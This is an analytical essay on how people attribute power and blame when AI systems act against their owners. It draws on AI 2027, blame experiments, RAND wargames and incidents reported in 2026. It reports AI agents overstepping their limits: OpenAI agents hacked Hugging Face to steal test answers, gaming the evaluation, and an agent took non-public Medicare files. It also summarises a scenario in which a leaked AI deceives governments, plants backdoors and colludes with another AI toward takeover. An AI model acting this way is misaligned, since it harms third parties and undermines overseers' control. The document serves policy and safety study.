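AI 2027 has another ending, in which OpenBrain goes back to a system that people can monitor and builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. This ending also includes rapid growth and a deal that involves the Chinese AI. An outsider with only the growth figures and the text of a treaty could hardly tell the two endings apart, but in this one it would be right to say that the committee had the power.

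In at least one historical case, a servant governed under its master's title. In 1764 the East India Company's army defeated the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, and his allies at Buxar. The following year he granted the Company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company governed as the emperor's revenue officer, paid him tribute and struck coins in his name until 1835. Few people who mattered took the coins as evidence that the emperor still ruled Bengal. He knew who had beaten him, and by 1767 Parliament in London was demanding a share of the revenue. A servant can therefore hold a province for decades without taking its master's title, but the Company had won its position in open war, and its rivals knew they were dealing with the Company.

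### Losing control when no AI is plotting

*Gradual Disempowerment* also applies its argument about states to the economy. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and governments do so because other governments have. About 60 percent of US national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumers account for around 70 percent of spending, so the economy has had to produce what people want. If wages fall towards zero, people may still live well on dividends or a basic income, but they will have less and less say in what the economy does.

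Economic statistics could easily hide the power that AI systems gain. They divide income between labour and capital, so they record whatever AI systems earn as a return to the systems' owners. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measuring AI's share of GDP as a separate category, along with how much AI systems spend unsupervised. Without such measures, people could take strong growth as a sign that nothing was wrong.

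Here, unlike in AI 2027, the control that records attribute to shareholders, ministers and voters may not belong to anyone, even an AI. Every system in the economy could defer to its owner when tested separately, and the economy could still be beyond anyone's control, because any owner who tried to change course would lose business to those who didn't.

How much of this amounts to a loss of control depends on whether people could reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. Dependence on AI and temporary delegation do not qualify, since people constantly delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume technical progress will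 continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. This matters because a financial crash or a scandal would give people an occasion to ask who had been making the decisions, and perhaps to take some of them back.

### One model, many owners

OpenBrain is the sole owner of its AI for most of *AI 2027*, so an investigator could at least start with one company's records. Real AI companies rent the same family of models to many customers, which may include two rival banks and the agency that regulates them. Each customer can see what its own copy does but has no reason to add up the effects of all the copies.

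Adding together the market shares of firms that use the same AI can greatly change how concentrated a market appears. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and summing the results. Ten firms with 10 percent each score 1,000, well below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. If all ten let the same model set their prices, and the copies really acted as one, combining their shares would give a score of 100², or 10,000, the same as for a monopoly, but the official figure would remain 1,000.

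*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 scenario written with the AI Futures Project, describes an extreme case. An American AI that its government has ordered shut down leaks its code onto the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It offers to help them keep up with the United States and says they can watch everything it does and shut it down at any time. More than a dozen governments cautiously start using it for unimportant tasks. Before long, some have put it in charge of aiming their drones and missiles, and it has hidden back doors in the military software of others. It is also secretly allied with China's leading AI, and the two together put their chance of taking over the world at 10 percent. Yet each host government can plausibly think of the AI as its own national tool.

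Adding together the power of the copies in that story makes sense because they have the same goal and communicate. Shared origins alone would not justify it. If a model is devoted to whichever client it works for, a hundred copies with different clients have the same character but a hundred different aims, and those working for rival banks will spend much of their effort working against each other. Customers may also have retrained their copies. But coordination can justify adding together the power of systems that have nothing else in common. The American and Chinese AIs in AI 2027 have different goals and come from rival companies, but they agree to support each other against humans.

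Correlated errors are a reason to add up the danger from an AI's separate deployments, but not to add up the power involved. In the 2026 scenario, a hospital network asks an AI to update its medication software. To make the software faster, the AI removes a rarely used safety check, and four patients die. Suppose ten networks had ordered the same update, each with a 1 percent chance of a fatal error. If the errors were independent, the chance of all ten failing would be one in 10²⁰. If the errors all came from the same flaw in the same model, that chance could be as high as one in 100. A regulator should care a great deal about that difference. But no AI would have gained anything from the deaths, and it would be a mistake to treat them as the work of a single hidden power.

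The total may also belong to a human developer who can still retrain or withdraw every copy. Once the code has leaked, nobody can do that. A commenter on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* asked when resources would pass from companies to the AIs themselves. Another replied that this would happen once enough military power was aligned to the AI to stop anyone from taking the resources back.

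Customers can overestimate their control over an AI even if its copies never communicate. A bank that could move to another supplier within a week has good reason to say that it controls its AI. But 500 banks may all be relying on the same alternative supplier, which can take on only 20 of them. Each bank's plan would work if that bank switched alone, but if all 500 had to replace the model at once, 480 of the plans would fail.

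## How observers decide who acted

When somebody breaks into a computer system or fires on a ship, outsiders have to work out who did it and on whose behalf, which is called *attribution*. They can't look up the answer, as they can with the owner of a patent or a bank account. A misaligned AI makes attribution harder because it may act from its owner's computers but against its owner's wishes.

### Seeing one plan behind a rival's actions

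The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), suggested that governments tend to see one another as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are. Diplomats see another state's finished policy, but not the bargaining, misunderstandings and ignored instructions that went into it. They look for a rational plan behind the policy, although they know that nobody could explain their own government's decisions that way. Jervis noted similar habits in labour disputes, where managers and unions may each wrongly believe that the other side takes its orders from headquarters. In the House of Representatives, Democrats and Republicans each tend to think that the other party is more disciplined.

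One of his cases comes from the late 1880s, when the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their representatives on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume, wrongly, that its own representatives were following instructions and that the other side's were carrying out official policy, so both governments grew more suspicious.

AI systems that exceed their instructions could cause the same confusion. Suppose two governments use AI to patrol a disputed stretch of sea, and one system starts harassing the other side's ships for reasons its commanders know nothing about. The other navy would see a policy of harassment. The government that owned the system might sincerely deny any such policy, and then treat the other navy's response as unprovoked. Jervis also thought that a government harmed by another's action tends to believe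 that the harm was its purpose.

He offered these ideas as hypotheses and illustrated them with historical examples, which can't show how common the mistakes are. Observers are sometimes right that a rival is centralised or that a provocation reflects its policy.

Jervis also discusses how people react to something they have no category for. In an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, people looked at playing cards, some of which had the wrong colour, such as red spades. They needed a long look to recognise one of these cards for the first time, but then identified others much faster. Observers might similarly be slow to recognise the first AI that acts against its owner, and quick to recognise the next. But people can also apply a familiar category too readily. In another experiment Jervis cites, advanced police students saw violence in ambiguous pictures more often than beginners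 did, though he stresses that we can't say which group was more accurate.

### From technical traces to a sponsor

Investigators of a cyberattack usually start with technical traces, such as the addresses the intruder connected from, the accounts it used and any code it left behind. They compare these with traces from earlier attacks, and may consider the intruder's working hours and apparent language. Then they ask what the intruder was after and who would have wanted it. Finally, they look for a sponsor, such as a criminal group or an intelligence service, which a government may name publicly.

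Attackers can forge the traces that investigators use to identify them. In 2018, malware that seemed to come from North Korea disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Two years later, the US Justice Department charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. The forged traces and the charges both pointed to a government, so investigators at least knew what kind of culprit to look for.

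If an AI had acted on its own, the technical traces might still lead investigators to the right company's servers, but they could go wrong when judging motive. They might invent a reason for the company to have wanted the attack, or clear it because they couldn't think of one. An intruder's working hours are also weak evidence if the intruder is software that runs all night. A sponsor is normally someone who ordered the attack or at least tolerated it, and the AI's owner might have done neither.

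### Who gets the blame when everyone knows the facts

Even when people know what an AI did, they have to divide the blame between it and the humans involved. Psychologists have tested how people do this, with conflicting results.

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) describes a study from early 2022 in which 180 people each read three of five stories about AI systems that had done something wrong, such as giving high-status people priority for Covid-19 vaccines. Joo based the stories on real incidents. Participants divided responsibility among four parties, giving an average of 40 percent to the programmers, 35 percent to the company, 17 percent to the government and only 8 percent to the AI.

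Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed it more. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived mind was associated with assigning about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility to the AI and 3 points less to the company. Participants did not assign significantly less responsibility to the programmers or the government. This was only a correlation, but Joo then ran experiments in which some participants read about a nameless program and others about "Tay", a tall 30-year-old who had a dog and liked *Star Wars*. Joo concluded that perceiving a mind in an AI makes people more likely to blame it.

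People give the AI far more of the blame when the question is asked differently. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with British and American participants about an AI and a human who both contribute to hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily. In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user had only asked an AI to make money, and that the AI had chosen to do so by hacking. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45.

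The next two experiments, with about 160 participants each, varied who decided what. The effect size in the table is the average gap between the two ratings divided by how much that gap varied from person to person. Psychologists usually call an effect size of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| What happens in the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human tells the AI to hack, and it does | 47 | 87 | 0.96 |
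| A human asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 74 | 50 | 0.48 |
| The AI decides to seek power, and hacks to pay for it | 73 | 49 | 0.44 |
| The AI tells a human to hack, and the human does | 57 | 87 | 0.73 |
| The AI asks for money, and a human chooses to hack | 26 | 94 | 1.80 |

Participants blamed the AI that decided to seek power no more than an AI that chose a criminal way to carry out a harmless request, although the power-seeking AI was clearly misaligned. They recognised that it had gone beyond its instructions, but seem to have given no extra weight to the fact that it had adopted its own goal. Participants also blamed a human who hacked on an AI's orders more than the AI that gave them. If an AI worked through people, those people would therefore probably take most of the blame, even if everybody knew about the AI's part.

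In another experiment, the story included the AI's developer, who had either ignored safety test results or failed to run the tests. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause of the harm. They attributed less of the harm to the user than before, but no less to the AI. So people can hold a company responsible and still see its AI as a cause.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* what happens when people aren't allowed to blame the AI, as in a real court. Their 199 American participants acted as jurors in two of four invented cases, which included a fake kidnapping and a loss of business data. At first, the jurors could divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36 percent gave the AI some fault in at least one case.

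Jurors disagreed about how independent the AI was. One gave it 65 percent of the fault for deleting a business's files without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35 percent for the same deletion, reasoning that the AI could only do what the company's settings allowed.

The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person, and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors had started with the same division: 10 percent for the victim, 40 for the company, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. One added the AI's share to the company's, raising it to 55 percent. Another increased the remaining shares in proportion, to 12 percent for the victim, 47 for the company and 41 for the user. The third raised the victim's share to 25 percent and the user's to 45, and cut the company's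 to 30.

The researchers could analyse 97 verdicts in which jurors had blamed the AI. In 71 of these, or 73 percent, some of the AI's share of the blame ended up with the victim or the user. If we count only verdicts in which the victim or user took on more than a proportional share, the figure falls to 26 out of 95, or 27 percent. Some of the AI's fault therefore went to people with less control over it than the company that owned it, instead of passing automatically to that company.

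Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and seeing a mind in it. This seems to conflict with Joo's result, but Nguyen and colleagues asked participants about the AI systems they used in daily life, whereas Joo asked about the AI in the story.

In a 2022 experiment, *Hiding Behind Machines*, people judged someone who had delegated a task more leniently after a bad outcome if the task had gone to a machine rather than another person. The delegator did not seem to lose a comparable amount of prestige when the machine succeeded. If that holds for companies, they will avoid some of the blame for their AI's failures and keep most of the credit for its successes. AI systems will mostly gain power through successes, so studies of blame may underestimate how readily people attribute an AI's power to its owner.

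In all of these experiments, the researchers told participants what each party had done, but in July 2026 investigators had to find this out for themselves.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the company's reconstruction, an intruder was active in its systems from July 9 to July 13. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the reconstruction at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

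Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system that had carried out many thousands of actions. But it also mentioned an "attacker", and the company did not know which model the attacker's agents were using. It suggested either a "jailbroken hosted model", meaning one that somebody had tricked into ignoring its restrictions, or an open-weight model, which people can download and modify. Either way, a person behind the AI would have wanted it to misbehave. Hugging Face reported the matter to law enforcement.

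Security specialists use "attacker" loosely, so the word alone doesn't prove that Hugging Face had a human in mind. The explanations it suggested are better evidence, because they left out what had happened. OpenAI had been testing its own models' hacking abilities with some of their restrictions turned off, and the models had gone beyond the test. Hugging Face was right that somebody had loosened the restrictions, but OpenAI had not intended an attack.

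The table shows how the two companies' understanding developed. The OpenAI dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Has no part in events yet | Traces an alert to agents taking a hacking test, and lets the test continue |
| July 9–13 | Detects the intrusion and stops it | Doesn't know that its agents are involved |
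| July 16–17 | Announces that an attacker has used an autonomous AI system | Asks, as a customer, whether the incident has affected its own data |
| July 19 | Still doesn't know who was responsible | Receives a new alert linked to the test, but sees no connection with Hugging Face |
| July 20 | Confirms that the two companies have found some of the same stolen credentials | Decides that its agents were probably responsible |
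| July 21 | Sees no malicious intent on OpenAI's part | Announces that its models did it |

On July 17, OpenAI was asking whether it was one of the victims of an intrusion that its own agents had carried out. It discovered their role by comparing records with Hugging Face, 11 days after the intrusion began. Besides the stolen credentials, Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI was also examining.

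The technical part of attribution therefore worked once both companies' records were available. Motive would have been a poor guide to who acted. Hugging Face later concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the answers, and few investigators would have guessed that from a list of people who might want to harm the company.

OpenAI's cooperation also helped identify the source of the attack. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might have gone on looking for a human hacker. In its technical report, OpenAI advises other organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction.

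### How the company became the attacker

The press readily accepted that the intruder was an AI. On July 20, the day before OpenAI came forward, Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) described the intruder as a fully autonomous agent. It also reported that the news drew even more attention because Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to analyse the attack.

OpenAI (2026) then announced that "a combination of OpenAI models" had been responsible. On July 22, Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, treated the models as the actors. A week later Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, still called the models "the culprits". Schneier's August 3 post concerned an "OpenAI Agent's Attack", but later that month he published a post whose title made the company the attacker, *Detailed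 Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face*.

The change wasn't complete. On August 27 the Washington Examiner still named the agents as the attackers in its headline, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Headlines are also weak evidence of what their writers think. Readers of any of these articles could have learned that an AI had acted without the company's permission.

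The Examiner was reporting on an independent investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, when people had assumed there were one or two. Some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In its reconstruction, Hugging Face had described what "the agent" did and inferred its goal, as if there had been only one. Jervis's hypothesis predicts this sort of mistake. But the agents had shared tools and resolved conflicts with one another, so it was reasonable to see a coordinated attack.

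Hugging Face also had to correct impressions of other organisations' roles. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face clarified on July 30 that the hacking test's maintainers had not taken part in OpenAI's use of it. The agents had also operated from a service hosted by the cloud company Modal, but Hugging Face explained that the service belonged to a Modal customer and that nobody had broken into Modal.

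There were good reasons to hold OpenAI responsible. Its staff decided after the alert on June 27 that they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 5, after another alert, staff found that agents had compromised an internal system. They took the system offline, but testing resumed two days later. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

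Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that had escaped. One commenter replied that prosecutors had been able to prove Morris's intent, which would be harder here because OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. On either view, OpenAI could be at fault for the intrusion without having intended it, but someone who read only the words "OpenAI's cyberattack" might easily conclude that the company had intended it.

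### If the model had been Chinese

Schneier also asked his readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company. "This would be an international crisis", he wrote.

In his hypothetical, the AI does exactly what OpenAI's models did but belongs to a Chinese company. Hugging Face's chief executive said on the day of OpenAI's announcement that he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. A Chinese company would have found it harder to persuade Americans that its model had broken into an American company to cheat on a test. A government that had ordered the attack could give the same explanation, and an innocent one would struggle to prove that it had given no order. Many Americans would probably have treated the company as an arm of the Chinese state, much as Chinese military researchers connected AlphaGo's abilities with American power.

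This is a guess about something that didn't happen. People did discuss the real incident in terms of rivalry with China. In Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI*, for example, the moderator asked what to make of Hugging Face turning to a Chinese model. But there are ways to make an innocent explanation more credible to a rival. According to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI and the independent investigators all published their August reports in Chinese as well as English. A Chinese company could have opened its records to outside investigators too, if its government had let it.

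The incident is much weaker evidence about how people would judge an AI's accumulated power. Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in, and it had logs of what the intruder did and when. The agents also lost their access when Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, and by July 25 OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model mainly responsible. If an AI gradually won a company more customers and longer contracts, there would be no intrusion to report, and the customers would have signed willingly.

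### The Medicare portal

In Australia, the AI's owner told the victim what had happened. On June 19 (June 18 in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending obtained non-public files from a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody in the Australian government seems to have noticed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, and it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, almost 12 weeks after the incident.

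Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the email the next day. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Because OpenAI had said one of its own models was responsible, officials never had to look for an attacker.

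The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public on September 23 and criticised OpenAI, which replied that its models had taken actions it did not intend. The government set up a task force, and the official response also included a parliamentary inquiry and a possible referral to the federal police. OpenAI was the obvious organisation to question, but the government's attention wasn't only on the company, because the incident also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

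Two days after the announcement, some security researchers questioned whether there had been a hack. Alexander Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that in archived copies of the website, its own code directed visitors to a part of the site that required no login. The agent might simply have followed that direction. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was a hack "in the normal sense of the term".

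Some evidence also supports a less innocent reading. In its email, OpenAI had told Services Australia that the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions and created a small test file there. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that groups of agents it linked to OpenAI had used real attack techniques on other websites in May and June while doing ordinary research tasks. One of those sites belonged to another Australian health agency. When Alexander Martin's article appeared, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs, which might have shown which reading was correct.

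In this case observers knew from the start whose AI it was, and the dispute was about what it had done. By September it was widely known that OpenAI agents had broken into places. That may have made officials quicker to see another break-in, like the police students who saw violence in ambiguous pictures, though the officials may also have been right. Whatever the agent did, OpenAI was responsible for waiting about a month after recording the incident to tell the Australians.

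OpenAI had found the incident only by going back through billions of evaluation and training runs. It then decided whom to tell and when. If the company had not looked, or had kept the result to itself, Services Australia might never have known there was anything to attribute.

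## How rivals respond to the firm or state they blame

A government or company that blames the principal for an AI's growing power can respond much as it would to any other rival. It can build a better AI, steal or copy the principal's, cut off the principal's chip supply, sabotage its projects, find allies or negotiate limits. Governments mostly developed these methods for dealing with other people, and their effects on an AI with its own aims vary widely.

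| Response | Effect on the principal's power | Effect on AI-held power |
|---|---|---|
| Build a competing AI | Shrinks the principal's lead but takes nothing away | Leaves the principal's AI alone, and may create AI-held power in the rival too |
| Steal or copy the model | Shrinks the lead faster and more cheaply | Theft puts the same system inside a second organisation, while imitation may carry over less |
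| Deny chips | Slows growth | Slows the AI's growth too, but leaves what it already holds |
| Form an alliance | Offsets the principal's power | Changes nothing directly, but increases it if the allies all come to depend on one AI |
| Sabotage projects | Reduces it, perhaps only for months | Reduces it if the damage reaches what the AI controls, but may increase it if the principal puts the AI in charge of its defences |
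| Negotiate limits | Caps it, along with the rival's own | Reduces it only if the limits cover what an AI can do without approval |

### Building and copying

In the drug company example, a foreign government paid a domestic firm to catch up. The subsidy doesn't reduce the power of the AI at the first company, and it may lead the domestic firm to defer to its own AI in the same way. If the leader is fast because its directors approve nearly everything their AI proposes, a follower that checks every proposal will struggle to catch up. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes this pressure among competing businesses, where managers who won't let AI guide their decisions fall behind those who will, and the work soon moves too fast for people to follow.

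Stealing the leader's model is quicker than building one. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a rival state could close a technological gap quickly and cheaply this way, and points out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Strict security may put off talented staff, and gathering a country's whole project in one place makes it easier for an enemy to destroy in a single attack.

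A stolen model comes with whatever aims its training gave it. The thieves would probably understand it less well than its developer, because they would lack the training records and the staff who tested it. Both countries would then rely on copies of one system, so the two AIs would be more likely to share the same aims. If the AI had arranged its own theft, as in Gloor's suggestion about an AI that sends its code abroad, investigators might still conclude that one state had robbed another.

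A company can also copy a model without stealing it, through *distillation*, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. This is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products. American officials have accused Chinese AI companies of copying American models this way.

It seems right to see this as a dispute about which companies took what from whom. If the Chinese companies did copy the models, people there presumably decided to do it, and there is no sign that an AI arranged it. But it also matters which preferences a copy inherits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained another model on them. The second model came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. The effect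 generally appeared only when both models had started from the same base model. If a Chinese company trained its own base model on answers from American models, that model would therefore probably not pick up hidden preferences this way, though it could still pick up any that showed in the text.

### Chips, allies and treaties

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies can still use these chips by renting time in data centres abroad, and American lawmakers have tried to close that gap.

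Rendall and colleagues write that the US government had repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia's H200 chips go to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that it had not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

Chip controls are the simplest example of how a rival might weaken an AI without ever suspecting it, because a chip shortage slows down both the AI and its owner. But a company that is short of chips still decides how to use the ones it has. It might give its AI a smaller budget. It might also stop leaving chips idle while people review the AI's plans, or cut back on safety tests, which need chips too. And the AI would keep any contracts and passwords it already had.

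Countries allied against a firm or state can offset its power by combining their markets or armed forces. If they also refused to let its AI run anything important in their countries, they would limit the AI's power too. But allies often want compatible equipment, and they might agree to rely on one AI supplier to keep up with their opponent. The supplier's AI could then gain power in all their countries at once, while their governments counted that power as the alliance's own.

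An agreement to limit AI on both sides might seem a more promising response. Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit in September 2026 when news broke that an OpenAI agent had obtained files from Australia's Medicare portal. Cory Alpert wrote in his Straits Times column *US v China* (2026) that the incident made the need for a Chinese-American agreement on AI especially clear, because an AI could start a war that neither country wanted. He worried both about AI systems going rogue and about bad actors operating them, so at least one commentator could respond to an American AI's misconduct without treating it as an American attack. However, a single column is weak evidence of how governments would react.

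A treaty could limit the states that deploy AI without limiting the power their AI systems hold. If two countries agreed to own no more than 10,000 military drones each, either might still let an AI choose the targets for all 10,000. To limit the AI's power, they would also have to agree on terms such as who could switch the system off or what it could do without a person's approval.

### A model of two rivals

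A simple model shows how much it matters how a rival carries out its response. Suppose a single scale could measure everything that states A and B could each use in a conflict. Dahl was right that real power has no such scale, so the numbers are only illustrative. A has a capacity of 100, of which 60 percent is AI-held. B has a capacity of 80, of which 20 percent, or 16, is AI-held.

| What B does | A's capacity (AI-held part) | B's capacity (AI-held part) | AI-held share of the total |
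|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 (60) | 80 (16) | 42% |
| Builds up, relying on AI as heavily as A does | 100 (60) | 110 (66) | 60% |
| Builds up, but keeps its own AI-held share at 20% | 100 (60) | 110 (22) | 39% |
| Cuts A back by taking only what A's AI holds | 80 (40) | 80 (16) | 35% |
| Cuts A back but takes nothing from A's AI | 80 (60) | 80 (16) | 48% |

B's leaders see that they are 20 points behind. If they catch up by relying on AI as heavily as A does, the rivalry is roughly balanced at 110 to 100, but the power held by AI rises from 76 of 180 points to 126 of 210.

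B's leaders have also lost power they could count on. At the start, they would have kept 64 points of B's capacity in a dispute with their own AI, but now they would keep only 44. A's leaders could count on only 40 of their 100 points all along. By that measure, B's leaders were already ahead, and they gave up 20 points of secure power to overcome the apparent lead of A's leaders.

B can build up without raising the AI-held share of the total. If B expands to 110 but keeps its own AI-held share at 20 percent, the AI-held share of the total falls slightly, to 39 percent. The danger comes from giving up supervision to grow faster, which is tempting if A got ahead that way.

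B could instead cut A's capacity to 80. In the best case for B, A's AI loses 20 points and A's leaders lose nothing, perhaps because B has disabled a data centre that only the AI could operate. A's AI then holds 50 percent of A's capacity, and AI-held power is 56 of the total 160 points, or 35 percent. If B's sanctions ruin factories that people still run, A's AI keeps its 60 points, which are now three-quarters of A's capacity, and the AI-held share of the total rises to 48 percent. If A's AI and A's leaders lose the same proportion, that share is 40 percent. B therefore can't tell from A's total loss whether it has weakened the AI.

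Adding the two AIs' shares of power together makes sense only if the AIs have shared aims or can strike a bargain. After the heavy build-up, two AIs acting together would have 126 points, against 84 for the people of both countries. Without shared aims or a bargain, one AI would have 60 and the other 66, and each would be weaker than the people combined. One AI might then help people resist the other. But the people would also have to act together, and two governments that have just been through an arms race may be unwilling to cooperate. Shared aims would be more plausible if B had stolen A's model. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs strike a bargain without shared aims.

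### Officials who didn't know whom to blame

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how people with government experience might respond to an attack before they know who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In two-hour sessions, they played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

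In the first half, the participants learned that a huge cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks in other countries, and the government couldn't work out who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents, whose goals were unknown, were spreading through computer systems around the world and had begun to take over factories.

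In every run, participants spent part of the first half discussing who had probably done it, because the best response to one culprit could rule out the best response to another:

- If China had done it, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also keep China from making a move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
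- If an AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI could spread.

The United States could hardly send forces to confront China while asking for its help. Locking down networks together would presumably mean telling Chinese officials which American systems were infected, which no government would want its enemy to know on the eve of a war. Chinese officials would have the same worry about letting Americans see their networks. Waiting for better evidence was also risky because the attackers might strike again, and participants who couldn't rule that out leaned towards more aggressive action.

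If an AI was responsible for an attack, blaming China would misdirect the American response and antagonise the country whose help the United States needed most. Wrongly blaming an AI for a Chinese attack would also be dangerous, because the American government might give China time and information while the attack was under way.

Participants looked for measures that would be useful whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications. They also wanted to isolate data centres that the attacker might have entered, and to plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. All of these would reduce what a hostile AI could do, even if officials ordered them with only China in mind.

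Some of the participants' other requests show that they needed to know more than whether an AI was responsible. They wanted to be able to identify the AI's origin or owner quickly, and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. In the second half, people in all four runs thought Chinese cooperation would be vital and wanted a private channel to Beijing that the two governments had set up in advance. But they still worried about China as a rival, and asked for ways to deter it and other states from taking advantage of the crisis.

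The exercise offers little evidence about how rivals would respond to an AI that gains power gradually. After a sudden attack that has killed 26 people, everyone knows there is a culprit to find, but a company that keeps winning contracts may not seem to have done anything that needs explaining. The organisers also identified the culprit halfway through, so the participants never had to work it out or decide whether to believe it. By then the AI agents weren't working for anyone, so nobody had to choose between acting against an AI and acting against its owner.

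The design limits what we can learn even about sudden attacks. No comparison group faced the same attack with, say, a known Chinese owner, and RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs. Smith and colleagues summarise the discussions without counting how many people favoured each response. They also chose to emphasise the risk of losing control of AI, and many of their participants already worked on AI policy. But the conflict between confronting China and cooperating with it doesn't depend on those details, because it follows from what each response would require.

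Two Moonshots, another RAND exercise in the series, opened with a Chinese government project instead of an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the exercise. Participants first heard that the Chinese Communist Party planned to spend $200 billion to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. Later, a leading American company said it had developed AGI and asked for the government's support.

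Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. In this exercise the AI would still have been working for a government or company, which is closer to the situation in the four-link argument. But participants probably already held these views, so the exercise isn't evidence that telling officials about AI-held power would change their minds.

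European officials also disagreed about how far to trust a possible adversary. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France responded to a story about criminals using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. A main question was whether to share threat information only with trusted countries or more widely, including with potential adversaries. The story then introduced an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone could download. The government didn't have the leverage over this model that it had over the first, because pressure on a developer does much less once other people have their own copies. The culprits were human throughout, so the exercises didn't test whether officials would recognise an AI acting for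 itself.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter one another from building dangerously powerful AI by threatening to disable it. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state has little reason to pursue AI dominance if it expects its rivals to wreck any attempt.

The threatened measures escalate gradually. Spies first find out what a rival is building. Agents or hackers may then secretly tamper with its training data or weights so that the finished AI performs badly. If that fails, the state can openly attack the computers that control the data centre's cooling or power. The next steps are missile strikes, then threats against targets unrelated to AI.

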